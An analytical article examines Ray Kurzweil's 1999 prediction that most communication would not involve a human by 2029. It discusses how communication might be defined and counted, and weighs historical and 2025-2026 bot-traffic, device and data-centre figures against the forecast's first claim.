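# Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that most communication would not involve a human by 2029

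## What Kurzweil predicted, and how his similar forecasts were graded

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 most communication would not involve a human. Kurzweil had built a reading machine for the blind and developed commercial speech recognition before he became famous for books about the future of computing. Their central idea is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially, and steadily enough to extrapolate. The last part of the 1999 book applies this idea to daily life. Its chapters describe 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense, under much the same headings (computers, education, communication, business and so on).

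The forecast is the last two sentences of the "Communication" part of the 2029 chapter: "The majority of communication does not involve a human ..." The paragraphs before them are about holograms and direct neural connections, and do not lead up to either sentence. Kurzweil gave no figure or example, and he did not define "communication" or name a unit for counting it. He appears not to have returned to the forecast since, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) or elsewhere, and no forecasting site appears to have a question on it.

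### The arithmetic of the two claims

Kurzweil's first claim is that more than half of all exchanges will be between machines. His second is that more than half of the exchanges involving a person will be between a person and a machine. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

If both are true, human-to-human communication must be under 25% of the total, because under the first claim less than 50% of communication involves a person, and under the second less than half of that is between people. But a share under 25% would not prove the first claim. If human-to-human communication fell to 20% and the other 80% split evenly between machine-to-machine and human-machine exchanges, 60% of communication would still involve a person.

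A common paraphrase of the forecast, "most communication is not between humans", is much weaker than what Kurzweil wrote. It requires only that human-to-human communication stay below 50%, which either of his claims alone would guarantee. In the last row below, the paraphrase holds but both claims fail.

| Machine-to-machine | Human-machine | Human-to-human | First claim | Second claim | Paraphrase |
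|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 15% | true | true | true |
| 90% | 3% | 7% | true | false | true |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | false | true | true |
| 40% | 25% | 35% | false | false | true |

### How Kurzweil expected it to happen

Kurzweil described how this would work in the "Business and Economics" part of his chapter on 2019, ten years before the prediction's date. By then, he wrote, the vast majority of transactions would include a simulated person, an animated figure that can hold a spoken conversation. Often no human would take part, because people would send their automated assistants to deal with other automated personalities. The assistants would skip natural language and communicate "by exchanging appropriate knowledge structures", which presumably means data in a form that programs can use directly. Molly, a fictional woman who chats with Kurzweil at the end of each chapter,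 offers in 2019 to have her virtual assistant contact his. Kurzweil did not say whether such an exchange counts as involving the human who ordered it.

Besides errands of this kind, the 2029 chapter describes machines that learn without human help, create significant new knowledge largely by themselves and share it with one another. Kurzweil predicted that machines would provide more than 10% of all computing capacity, including that of human brains, in 2019 and more than 99% in 2029. If machines do nearly all of the world's information processing, it would be reasonable to infer that most messages pass between them, though he did not explicitly make that argument.

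Other conditions in the 2029 chapter bear on the second claim. Computers appear to pass valid forms of the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person over a text link and tries to tell which is which, although people still argue about the result. Such a machine could stand in for a person in most conversations. Ear and eye implants are in wide use, and the ear implants carry communication in both directions between the wearer and the worldwide network, so people would be in contact with machines for much of the day. Kurzweil also wrote that no sharp division remains between the human world and the machine world. Molly spends 2029 in meetings about the census, where people dispute who counts as a person. Anyone judging the prediction in such a world would have trouble sorting exchanges into human and machine ones.

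At least one source, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on the personal blog Future and Cosmos, marked Kurzweil's prediction about transactions in 2019 as a miss, on the grounds that very few transactions included a simulated person. That counts against his timetable for the animated salesman, but has less bearing on programs that deal with each other in the background, which need no face or voice.

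### Grades for the closest 2009 forecasts

The chapter on 2009 contains an early version of the same idea. It predicts that people will handle routine business by speaking to a "language user interface", often one with an animated personality, and that buying something from it will be like a video call with a simulated person. A second passage describes intelligent assistants that find information, answer questions and conduct transactions. Kurzweil (2010) graded both predictions "Partially correct" in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He argued that all the capabilities existed and that Siri, then a new iPhone app, came close to the assistant he had described. But he conceded that language interfaces were not yet ubiquitous, contrary to his forecast, and probably would not be for some years.

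*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) is the best-known independent grading, done by volunteers recruited largely through LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first graded ten randomly chosen forecasts himself, including the passage on language interfaces. He marked it "weakly true" because Siri fitted the description apart from the missing face, and he took "ubiquitous" to mean that such systems could be found everywhere, which is easier to satisfy than everyone having one. In the comments, one reader marked the passage false and could not recall ever using such a system for a simple business transaction. Another thought Armstrong was too cautious, since almost every large company already answered its phones with voice recognition.

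For the full exercise, Armstrong split the passage into separate statements. In his write-ups, he gives the volunteers' totals but not their marks on each statement. One statement, that language interfaces often come with animated personalities, was missing from the list a second group of volunteers used, and Armstrong does not explain why in his companion post on the method.

Two other grades in Kurzweil's 2010 review also help in judging the communication forecast, because they show how he grades a claim about a majority and a claim whose unit is undefined. He had predicted that by 2009 people would create the majority of text by dictation. In 2010 he admitted that they did not, but still graded the forecast "Partially correct"; Armstrong marked it false. Kurzweil had also predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online, without defining "transaction". He graded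 this forecast "Correct", mainly citing banking and the financial markets, where currency trades run to trillions of dollars a day and automated programs break up large orders into many tiny ones. He did not use shop purchases as evidence. If he graded the communication forecast the same way, he would probably count every message that one program sends to another.

### Overall scores

Kurzweil first gave a total for his 2009 predictions in January 2010, after the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed to be wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he replied that the book made 108 predictions for that year and that 89 were "entirely correct". In a later review, he counted 147 predictions in the same chapter and called 115 (78%) entirely correct. He had divided the text into smaller pieces, and he rated 17 of them only partially correct, compared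 with 3 in the earlier count.

Both totals have a further category, "essentially correct", with 13 predictions in the first count and 12 in the second. Kurzweil used it for things that had not happened by the end of 2009 but that he expected within a year or a few years. He defended the category by citing his $20,000 bet against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, Kurzweil wrote, he would lose the money, but his vision of the future would still be essentially correct, since his critics think him wrong by decades or centuries. By that standard, it would also count in favour of the communication forecast if most communication stopped involving a human in the early 2030s. But the forecast in the book is dated 2029, so testing it as written means using that date.

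Independent graders scored the 2009 predictions much lower. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong told them to allow Kurzweil two extra years, to the end of 2011, but not to give him the benefit of the doubt. They were to interpret ambiguous statements as a reader in 1999 would have. Armstrong reported that 42% of the assessments rated a statement true or weakly true and 46% rated it false or weakly false, with the rest undecided. The second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes also reviewed the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong.

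These percentages are less reliable than they look, because they depend on how the grader divides a forecast into separate statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, and wondered why a failed forecast about roads should earn half marks. No one graded a rival forecaster by the same rules. Armstrong considered Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

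The longer forecasts did worse. In 2020 a new group of 34 volunteers graded 105 statements from the 2019 chapter. About 24% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true", and about 65% were "false" or "weakly false", mostly "false". Five statements received only "false" grades. All five come from the "Communication" part of that chapter, but they concern three-dimensional phone calls and touch at a distance and have little to do with who or what is communicating. One commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. If so, the communication forecast is of the kind he did better on, since it depends more on capable programs than on implants. Others suspected that his forecasts take about twice as long as he allows, in which case a thirty-year forecast from 1999 would come true around 2059.

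### The dispute over his wording

John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, complained in his IEEE Spectrum article that scoring Kurzweil is "a difficult and contentious exercise" because the wording of the predictions gives him so many ways to avoid being marked wrong. In one of Rennie's examples, Kurzweil counted his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as correct because a few such products existed, and pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Kurzweil had also said that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and he argued that many if not most new semiconductors already qualified. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would reach only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and about 6% of the rest. Rennie thought Kurzweil relied on literal readings when they helped him but objected to them otherwise.

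Kurzweil had already answered this kind of criticism in his reply to Anissimov. He wrote that he favoured holding futurists to account, but that reviewers should not pick out the failures or make "myopic interpretations of both the words used and the current reality". He also objected to Rennie's article, particularly to the word "foolproof", which the magazine admitted an editor had inserted.

Kurzweil could not defend the communication forecast by pointing to a few examples, as he did with the eyeglasses, because both of its sentences contain the word "majority". He could still defend it by how he defines "communication", much as he used currency trading to settle what counted as a transaction.

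## Deciding what counts as communication and how to count it

Before comparing Kurzweil's forecast with any figures, a judge has to decide which exchanges count as communication, when a person is involved in one, and what unit to count in. Kurzweil left all of this open, and any of these choices can reverse the verdict. He is unlikely to have meant a definition that would have made the forecast true when the book came out, since that would have left nothing to predict.

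### Which exchanges count

"Communication" can be read broadly, as any transfer of data between two parties, or narrowly, as only the exchange of meaningful content, of the kind people have with one another. A thermostat that reports the temperature to a boiler every minute communicates 1,440 times a day under the broad reading and not at all under the narrow one.

Both readings appear in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), the founding text of information theory, published fifty years before Kurzweil's book. In the opening essay, Warren Weaver defined communication as all the procedures by which "one mind may affect another", including speech, writing, music, theatre, ballet and "in fact all human behavior". He added that a broader definition might sometimes be preferable, one that includes the ways one mechanism affects another, such as when a device that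 tracks an aircraft and predicts its path affects a guided missile chasing that aircraft.

Weaver also separated the technical problem of sending symbols accurately from the problems of conveying the intended meaning and influencing what the receiver does. Claude Shannon's mathematics deals directly only with the technical problem, for which a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can be equivalent. An engineer who uses "communication" in this sense has no reason to exclude machines.

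Kurzweil's usage gives some support to each reading. In the chapter on 2009, he wrote of communication between components such as microphones, displays and printers, which only the broad reading covers. But his sections headed "Communication" are almost entirely about people, with topics such as translated phone calls, remote meetings and holograms. In his passage on the assistants of 2019, machines "communicate" by exchanging knowledge structures, which are meaningful content even if no person reads them. The narrow reading can therefore include machines. For example, a program's request to a shop's server for the price of a kettle counts, because a customer could ask a sales assistant the same question.

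The broad reading is easier to apply, since networks record their traffic automatically and nobody records which of it is meaningful. The narrow reading is probably closer to what an ordinary reader would have understood in 1999, which is the standard Armstrong set for his volunteers. However, it must include face-to-face conversation, which is hard to count because it leaves no record on any network. Weaver's definition covers such conversation, and Kurzweil did not exclude it.

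### When a person is involved

Most messages between people now pass through machines. An email may cross several servers, and a judge who counted every transfer would count one human message as several machine messages. Weaver avoided this by separating the source and destination of a message from the equipment between them. When two people talk, their brains are the source and destination, while the voice and ear only transmit and receive. By the same logic, a server that relays a message between two people is not a party to it.

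A film works the same way. People made it, a person watches it, and the streaming service relays it. Kurzweil's 2019 chapter lists watching films and reading books alongside phone calls in its part on communication. Under the broad reading, a film is therefore human-to-human communication, even though the viewer deals only with a machine, which may also have picked the film. If watching a screen counted as communicating with a machine, television might have made Kurzweil's second claim true long before he wrote it. Bohn and Short (2012), in *Measuring Consumer Information*, estimated that Americans spent 7.4 hours a day with media of all kinds in 1960. The narrow reading excludes films, because the viewer and the film-makers do not exchange anything.

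AI-drafted messages are harder to classify. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) treats them as communication between people in which a program modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. One of its examples is Gmail's suggested replies, where the user picks one of several ready-made answers. The result is still a message from one person to another, however little the sender wrote. The paper excludes conversations with Siri or Alexa, which are human-machine communication, because those assistants do not represent another person.

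Hancock and colleagues also expected programs to act with much less supervision, for example by sending birthday wishes, arranging meetings or conducting online dating conversations. They would include a political candidate's bot that talks to thousands of voters. This makes sense for studying how AI changes relations between people, but less sense for judging this forecast, because a candidate who never sees the conversations is not involved in them in any ordinary sense. A better rule is to treat the machine as the sender unless a person wrote, chose or approved the particular message. Under that rule, the voters are communicating with a machine. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then emails it to a colleague has taken part in two exchanges, one with a machine and one with a person.

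The first claim depends most on how we count delegated exchanges, in which machines deal with each other and at least one acts on the instructions of a person who takes no part. Arguably the person is still involved, because the software is only a tool. W3C TAG, which oversees web architecture for the web's main standards body, uses the term "user agent" for any software that interacts with websites on a user's behalf. Browsers are the most common kind, but voice assistants and generative AI systems can also qualify, and W3C TAG holds that all of them owe the user loyalty. If a person who visits ten online shops with a browser is involved in those exchanges, it may seem arbitrary to say that a person who sends an assistant to the same shops is not.

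Commercial law treats whether a person is responsible for a transaction separately from whether a person took part in it. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the US states, people are bound by what their "electronic agents" do, even if nobody reviews a particular transaction. But the official commentary distinguishes transactions by whether a human acts on each side. Someone who orders a book from a website deals with a machine. When a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer accepts the order and processes the shipment, no human acts on either side, and the commentary calls this "a fully automated transaction". UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, kept the same separation in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, even if nobody reviews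 them or intervenes.

Kurzweil does not seem to have counted responsibility for a machine as involvement in its communication. If he had, the first claim could never come true, since some person or company is answerable for every machine. He described the errands that he expected people to delegate to assistants in 2019 as having "no human involved", which is very close to the wording of his sentence about 2029. Elsewhere in the 2019 chapter, he expected the law to require a responsible human even for transactions that a machine had initiated, so he treated responsibility and involvement as separate. That passage is about transactions rather than communication in general, but it is the nearest he came to giving a rule.

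A judge who finds this too generous to Kurzweil could use a stricter rule, under which communication for a task that someone specifically requested counts as involving that person. Traffic from search crawlers and scheduled backups would still count as involving no one.

The line between using a browser and delegating to a program is also blurry. Nottingham, an engineer who works on web standards, pointed out in 2011 that browsers run updates and background checks when nobody is at the keyboard. A proposed web convention, *HTTP Agent Profile (HAP)*, defines an agent as a program that sends requests without a human "directly driving each interaction", which puts AI assistants in the same class as crawlers. Taken literally, this definition might also cover the dozens of requests for images and scripts that follow a single click. It makes more sense to count a person as involved when a page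 loads for them to look at, but not when a program reads it for them.

### Messages, bytes, words or time

Suppose a person asks an AI assistant to compare prices. The assistant sends 200 web requests (messages asking a server for a page or data), gets 200 replies and reports back. Only the question and the report involve the person directly, so 400 of the 402 messages, or 99.5%, involve no human. If delegating the task counts as involvement, that share falls to zero.

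The choice of unit matters nearly as much. Suppose each reply is a 100-kilobyte page of 500 words, and each request takes half a second to answer. The question and report together contain 170 words and take two minutes of the person's time. In a second version, the report also includes a five-minute video review with 750 spoken words, streamed at 4 megabits a second, the rate Bohn and Short used for a digital cable channel.

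| Unit | Share without a human, text report | Share without a human, report with video |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Words | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Bytes | over 99.9% | 12% |
| Time | 45% | 19% |

One short video contains more bytes than 200 web pages. Bohn and Short found the same effect in their survey of the media Americans used outside work in 2008. Television, computer games and cinema made up more than 99% of the bytes, leaving less than 1% for everything else, including phone calls, books and radio. The same researchers had earlier reported that the Internet's share was under 1% by bytes, 15.6% by hours and 24.7% by words, according to Communications of the ACM.

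Bytes provide a common measure for speech, text and pictures, and network operators already record them. But byte counts mainly reflect picture quality. One of Bohn and Short's colleagues objected that a football game on television is the same amount of information in high definition as in the old analogue format. Weaver gave a more extreme example, in which a sender can choose only between the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes", so a single binary digit is enough to transmit either.

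Counting words allows a fairer comparison between speech and text, but it leaves out pictures and suits machines badly, since much of what programs exchange is not in words. Measuring time can give different results for the same messages, depending on whether they are sent one after another or at once. In the example, the machines' 100 seconds assume that the assistant contacts the shops one after another. If it contacted 20 at once, it would finish in five seconds, and the share without a human would drop from 45% to 4%. Time is therefore a poor unit for the first claim. It works much better for the second, where every exchange involves a person and the hours show how people divide their attention.

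Counting messages is closest to how people already count calls, letters and emails. Kurzweil would probably choose it too, judging by how he graded his forecast about online transactions. The count depends on how a program splits up its work, though. If the assistant could get the same prices from 20 combined lists, it would need 20 requests instead of 200, and the share without a human would be 95%. That is still a large majority, so this affects the first claim less than the choice between messages and bytes does.

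No general census of information shows, in any of these units, whether most communication involves a human. Bohn and Short measured data only when it reached a person. When their university, UC San Diego, announced the earlier report, it said that machine-to-machine data would be left to later ones. Another census, which Bohn and Short describe, measured the world's capacity to communicate without distinguishing between people and machines at the receiving end. A judge therefore has to work from partial counts, such as those of web requests.

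### What was already true in 1999

If the broad reading of "communication" includes signals inside a computer, the prediction was already true in 1999. A good home computer of that year could make about 100 million transfers a second between its processor and its memory. If all six billion people had talked at once, at three words a second, they would have produced 18 billion words a second, and about 180 such computers could have made as many transfers. The broad reading therefore needs a limit, and the simplest is to count only messages that pass between separate systems over a network.

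The best estimates of network traffic from the time are in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), by Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T Labs. They estimated monthly traffic on US long-distance networks at the end of 1997. The telephone network carried about 40,000 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), the public Internet 2,500 to 4,000, private lines leased by organisations 3,000 to 5,000, and other public data networks 500. The telephone's share was therefore 81% to 87%. At the growth rates they reported, the share would still have been about two-thirds to three-quarters at the end of 1999. They expected data to overtake voice around 2002.

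These figures make it very unlikely that the first claim was already true when measured in bytes, at least on long-distance lines. The telephone figure includes a "large but unknown fraction" of fax and modem calls, according to Coffman and Odlyzko. But even if no person had been involved in any of the data traffic, about 40% of the telephone traffic would also have had to be between machines for communication without people to make up half the total. Faxes usually went from one person to another, and many modem calls connected people at home to the Internet. People were also involved in much of the data traffic. Home users alone accounted for about 1,000 terabytes of Internet traffic a month, and Coffman and Odlyzko expected office users to bring the total to at least 2,000.

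The estimates cannot show what share of communication involved no human, because they divide traffic by network rather than by who was communicating. A web page sent to a reader counts as data, and so would a phone call made over the Internet. The estimates also leave out local office networks, although most data traffic was local. Voice dominates the totals partly because the telephone network reserved 128,000 bits a second for each call, or about a megabyte a minute. If calls had been compressed to a quarter of that rate, they would have come to 10,000 terabytes, or 51% to 63% of the total, although data can be compressed too.

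Coffman and Odlyzko did not count messages either. Dividing 6,000 terabytes of data into 300-byte packets gives 20 trillion packets, or 500 for every minute of long-distance calls. But a packet is usually only a fragment of a message, and many of these packets were going to somebody's browser. Coffman and Odlyzko attributed the web's sudden growth in 1995 and 1996 to millions of new users and easier browsers, so the first claim was probably false for web requests in 1999. This is an inference from traffic volumes rather than a count of requests.

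The narrow reading leaves much less doubt. Computers already placed orders with other computers, as in the carmaker example, but those orders have to be weighed against all human conversation. The US telephone network alone carried around 275 billion minutes of calls a month, including local calls, or about half an hour a day for every American.

Each definition below passes this test for at least one of the two claims. Under all of them, a machine that only relays a message is not a party to it, and a delegated exchange counts as involving no human.

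| Definition | What the judge counts | First claim in 1999 | Second claim in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading, by messages | Web requests and other messages between separate systems | probably false | uncertain |
| Broad reading, by bytes | The data in those messages | very probably false | probably false |
| Narrow reading, by messages | Questions, answers, offers, orders and news, including speech | false | false |
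| Narrow reading, by time | Hours people spend in such exchanges | not a usable test | false |

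## Testing the first claim: how much communication has no human in it

Kurzweil's first claim already holds by some measures but not by others. Bots (software that sends requests or messages automatically) now request more web pages than people do, but make only about a third of all web requests. Most bytes on the public Internet are video for human viewers, while most traffic inside data centres passes between machines. Under the narrow reading, which counts only meaningful exchanges, the claim is probably still false.

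### How companies tell bots from people

Whether a web request comes from a person has to be inferred from technical clues. The largest public data set comes from Cloudflare, an American company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the company can score each request from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), and it treats requests scoring below 30 as automated or likely automated. Fixed rules catch software with known fingerprints. A machine learning model makes most of the detections, using the request's headers, the session and signals from the browser to estimate the chance that the sender is human. A hidden script can also detect browsers that software operates without a visible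 window.

Bot detection systems make mistakes in both directions. Cloudflare gives a score of 1 to any request without a User-Agent header, the line in which software identifies itself, and acknowledges this often produces false positives. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems mistakenly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic.

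Many bots also pass as people. The *Bad Bot Report* (2026), from the French technology group Thales, found that 41% of malicious bot traffic in 2025 was labeled as coming from the Chrome browser. That figure covers only the bots Thales caught. Some operators route their requests through home Internet connections, so the traffic seems to come from ordinary households.

A change in how bots are counted can also look like a change in traffic. On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare's worldwide bot share jumped by about two percentage points, and the shares for the United States, Germany and Singapore jumped too. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), an analysis of Cloudflare's data, attributes this to a probable change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated.

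### Web pages and web requests

| Source | What it counts | Period | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | Traffic to sites it protects | 2024 | 51% |
| Thales | Traffic to sites it protects | 2025 | 53% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for HTML pages | January 2025 | about 57% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for HTML pages | 2 December 2025 | 53% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for HTML pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
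| Cloudflare | All web requests | July to September 2025 | 30.1% |
| Cloudflare | All web requests | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |

The 57.5% figure became news in June 2026, when Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that he had expected this in 2027 and that he called the underlying classification "a bit messy". Cloudflare's most recent statement, *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, puts the automated share of traffic at more than half.

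Cloudflare's own earlier figures contradict Prince's claim that the crossover was the first in the Internet's history. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reported that people made about 43% of HTML requests at the start of 2025, almost the same share as in June 2026. Bots other than AI crawlers and Google's crawler made half of the requests. In early June 2025, those bots led people by 25 percentage points, which implies a human share of 29% to 35%. The human share then rose to 47% by December.

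Thales dates the crossover, when the human share fell below half, to 2024. In its figures, that share rose from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019, then fell every year to 47% in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) says the crossover for older kinds of bot happened more than a decade ago, which does not fit the Thales figures.

The two companies sample different websites. Thales's customers pay for protection against attacks, and malicious bots alone made up 40% of their traffic. People accounted for 73% of traffic to gambling sites but only 16% to entertainment and arts sites, so a different mix of customers would change the total. Thales also blocked 17.2 trillion bot requests in 2025. Its total probably includes them, in which case some of the 53% never reached a website.

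Cloudflare's figure also includes failed requests. Between July and September 2026, 37% of crawlers' requests got an error, for example because the site refused them or the page did not exist. If all bots failed at that rate and people never did, bots would have received only about 46% of the pages delivered in June.

The biggest difference is between counting HTML pages and counting all web requests. Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* bases its headline figure on requests for HTML pages. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests images, scripts and fonts, which many bots skip. The June figures imply that people's browsers made about two and a half times as many requests per HTML page as bots did.

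Cloudflare (2026) had added a content-type filter to its public chart two weeks before Prince's announcement, so readers could compare the two counts. A flyingpenguin blog post, *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, accuses Prince of presenting the HTML figure as a fact about the whole Internet. That criticism of his wording is fair, but the HTML count is arguably better for judging Kurzweil's prediction, because someone who opens a single page has taken part in one exchange rather than dozens. However, it omits most of the data that apps and other programs exchange with servers.

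The first claim therefore holds by a modest margin for web page requests, but fails when all web requests are counted. Both companies sell bot management, and Cloudflare also handles payments from crawlers to websites, so both have a commercial interest in high estimates. That is a reason to be cautious about their headlines, although the lower figure also comes from Cloudflare's data.

### Whether bots will outnumber people 1,000 to one

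In August 2026, Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, forecast that non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years if current trends continued. He added that his predictions had been wrong before, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026).

To reach 1,000 to one, the ratio of bot to human requests would have to multiply by about 3.7 every year from the June HTML figure, or by 4.5 from the figure for all web requests. The ratio for all web requests grew by 28% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The HTML ratio swung widely between the start of 2025 and June 2026 but was almost the same at both dates.

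If the 28% growth continued, bots would pass half of all web requests early in 2029, just in time for Kurzweil's date, and reach about 65% in 2031. But one year's growth is a weak basis for extrapolation, especially if part of it came from reclassification.

Seifert's forecast makes more sense if AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, come to dominate traffic. In Prince's example, a person shopping for a camera might check five retailers, while an agent could check 5,000 sites.

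### AI agents and older bots

So far, traffic from AI agents is growing fast from a low base. HUMAN Security, another seller of bot protection, found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Osmonbekov reports that within this total, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851%, or nearly 80-fold. But crawlers gathering training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, and agents remained a tiny share.

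Other companies divide AI traffic differently but also find that most of it comes from crawlers. Thales attributed 85% of detectable AI traffic to crawlers and 15% to programs that fetch pages in response to a user's prompt. TechnologyChecker, using Cloudflare's breakdown of AI crawling for the third quarter of 2026, found that 48% was for training, 39% for mixed purposes, 8% for search and under 4% for users' requests.

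These shares probably understate agent traffic, since an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look like a person. Mislabeled bots can also make AI traffic look larger than it is. In *Cloudflare*, a column for Search Engine Journal, Manic (2026) describes a site whose largest "AI crawler" was a program scanning for login credentials under a nonprofit's name.

The distinction matters because a stricter judge might count a request an agent makes for a person as involving that person. That would reverse the result for the June HTML figure only if more than 13% of bot requests were of this kind. The detected shares suggest that the proportion was not that high, though Anthropic's page-fetching agent alone made nearly 6% of requests from verified bots in September. If agents take over much of people's browsing, the verdict could depend by 2029 on how these requests are counted.

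### Connected devices

Sensors, meters, cameras and machines also send messages automatically. The research company IoT Analytics, in *State of IoT 2025* (2025), expected 21.1 billion such devices to be online by the end of that year, not counting phones, computers and tablets. The company estimates that they have outnumbered those personal devices since about 2020. Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, estimated that roughly 4 billion such devices were connected through mobile networks at the end of 2024, less than half the number of mobile subscriptions.

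A majority of devices may not send a majority of messages, because some report every second and others once a day. Smart speakers and televisions also spend part of their time serving people directly.

By a rough calculation, bots and the 21.1 billion devices together would match people's web requests if each device sent a message every three minutes on average. Cloudflare handled an average of 81 million web requests a second in 2025, according to Belson, or 7 trillion a day. About a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare, and if the rest is similar, the total is about 35 trillion a day. At the latest shares, people make about 10 trillion more of these requests than bots do, so the devices would have to send that many messages a day.

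That rate is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it. Under the broad reading, which counts any transfer of data, the first claim may therefore already be true by number of messages, even though it is false for web requests alone.

### Bytes on public networks

The claim fails on the public Internet if communication is measured in bytes. Sandvine, which sold traffic-management equipment to network operators, estimated in its *Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2023) that video made up about 65% of traffic in 2022. Ericsson's estimates for mobile networks are roughly three-quarters. Streamed films count as communication between people under the broad reading.

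Even if all non-video traffic passed between machines, it would make up only about 35% of the total. Machine traffic would reach half only if nearly a quarter of all video also went unwatched, like the footage that security cameras send to storage. Much of the non-video traffic consists of games, social media and downloads for people, so the machine share is probably well below 35%.

Scrapers can still take up a lot of capacity on particular sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, according to Tech Times. The bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of scrapers collecting training data.

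### Traffic inside and between data centres

The public Internet carries only a small part of the data that computers exchange. Cisco, the network equipment maker, forecast in its last *Global Cloud Index* (2018) that data centres would handle 20.6 zettabytes in 2021 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). About 71.5% would stay inside a single data centre, 13.6% would go between data centres, and 14.9% would go to or from users.

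On these figures, 85% of bytes would move between machines, so the first claim was on course to be true by a wide margin. But the figures come from an old forecast that Cisco has not updated.

Newer figures from operators mostly describe capacity. Google said in 2024 that one of its data-centre networks could carry 13 petabits a second, enough for everyone on Earth to make a video call at once. The growth of AI has probably increased traffic inside data centres further, because the thousands of chips that train a large model must constantly exchange results.

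Whether any of this counts depends on what a judge regards as a separate system. A web search may set off messages among thousands of servers. A judge could treat the servers as separate machines communicating or as parts of one very large computer, in which case their messages would be excluded, like transfers between a processor and its memory. If a judge excludes all traffic inside a single data centre, Cisco's forecast puts 48% of the remaining traffic between data centres and 52% between data centres and users. Some of the 48% is video on its way to viewers.

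It is also unclear whether machines already had a majority of this traffic in 1999, since Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates leave out local networks.

### Meaningful exchanges between machines

The narrow reading excludes most sensor reports and internal server traffic. For the prediction to hold, the remaining machine communication, mainly requests for pages and prices, has to exceed all communication involving humans, including face-to-face conversation.

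*Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl et al., 2007) used recordings of students in the United States and Mexico to estimate that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. If 8 billion people speak that much, and each turn in a conversation is a ten-word message, people exchange nearly 13 trillion spoken messages a day.

Bots request more web pages than people do, but the difference is too small to offset human speech. Of every 100 page requests in June, bots made 15 more than people did. If each request and its reply count as two messages, that difference would match human speech only at about 43 trillion page requests a day. The earlier estimate of 35 trillion covers requests of every kind, and HTML pages are only some of them.

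AI agents could add a great deal of communication that involves no human, at first mostly with ordinary programs. Stripe, a payments company, reported that agents issued 70% of the commands used to access its data, according to Osmonbekov. At Alpaca, which provides access to stock trading, agents' share of requests rose from single digits to 30% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Both companies' customers are largely software developers, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider economy. PitchBook, a financial research company, estimated that agents were handling only about 1% of the work that people could plausibly give them.

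Agents also communicate with each other. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, gives agents from different companies a common way to describe their abilities, assign tasks and return results. Agents can also work together within one product. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several others, which search at the same time and report back. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as ordinary chats, although this includes the agents' reading and reasoning, not just their messages to each other.

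The most visible example is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It soon had about 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind them and that the site did not check whether a poster was an AI. Even if every registered agent had posted 100 times a day, the total would have been about 0.001% of the estimate for human speech.

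No total exists for communication between agents. Most of it happens inside companies' private systems, and agents running in the same program can exchange text without sending anything over a network that an outsider could monitor. Companies also have no common definition of a message. Weiss and colleagues estimate that 2.5 billion people regularly use generative AI. To match human speech alone, agents would have to exchange about 5,000 messages a day for each of those users.

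## Testing the second claim: whether people communicate more with machines than with each other

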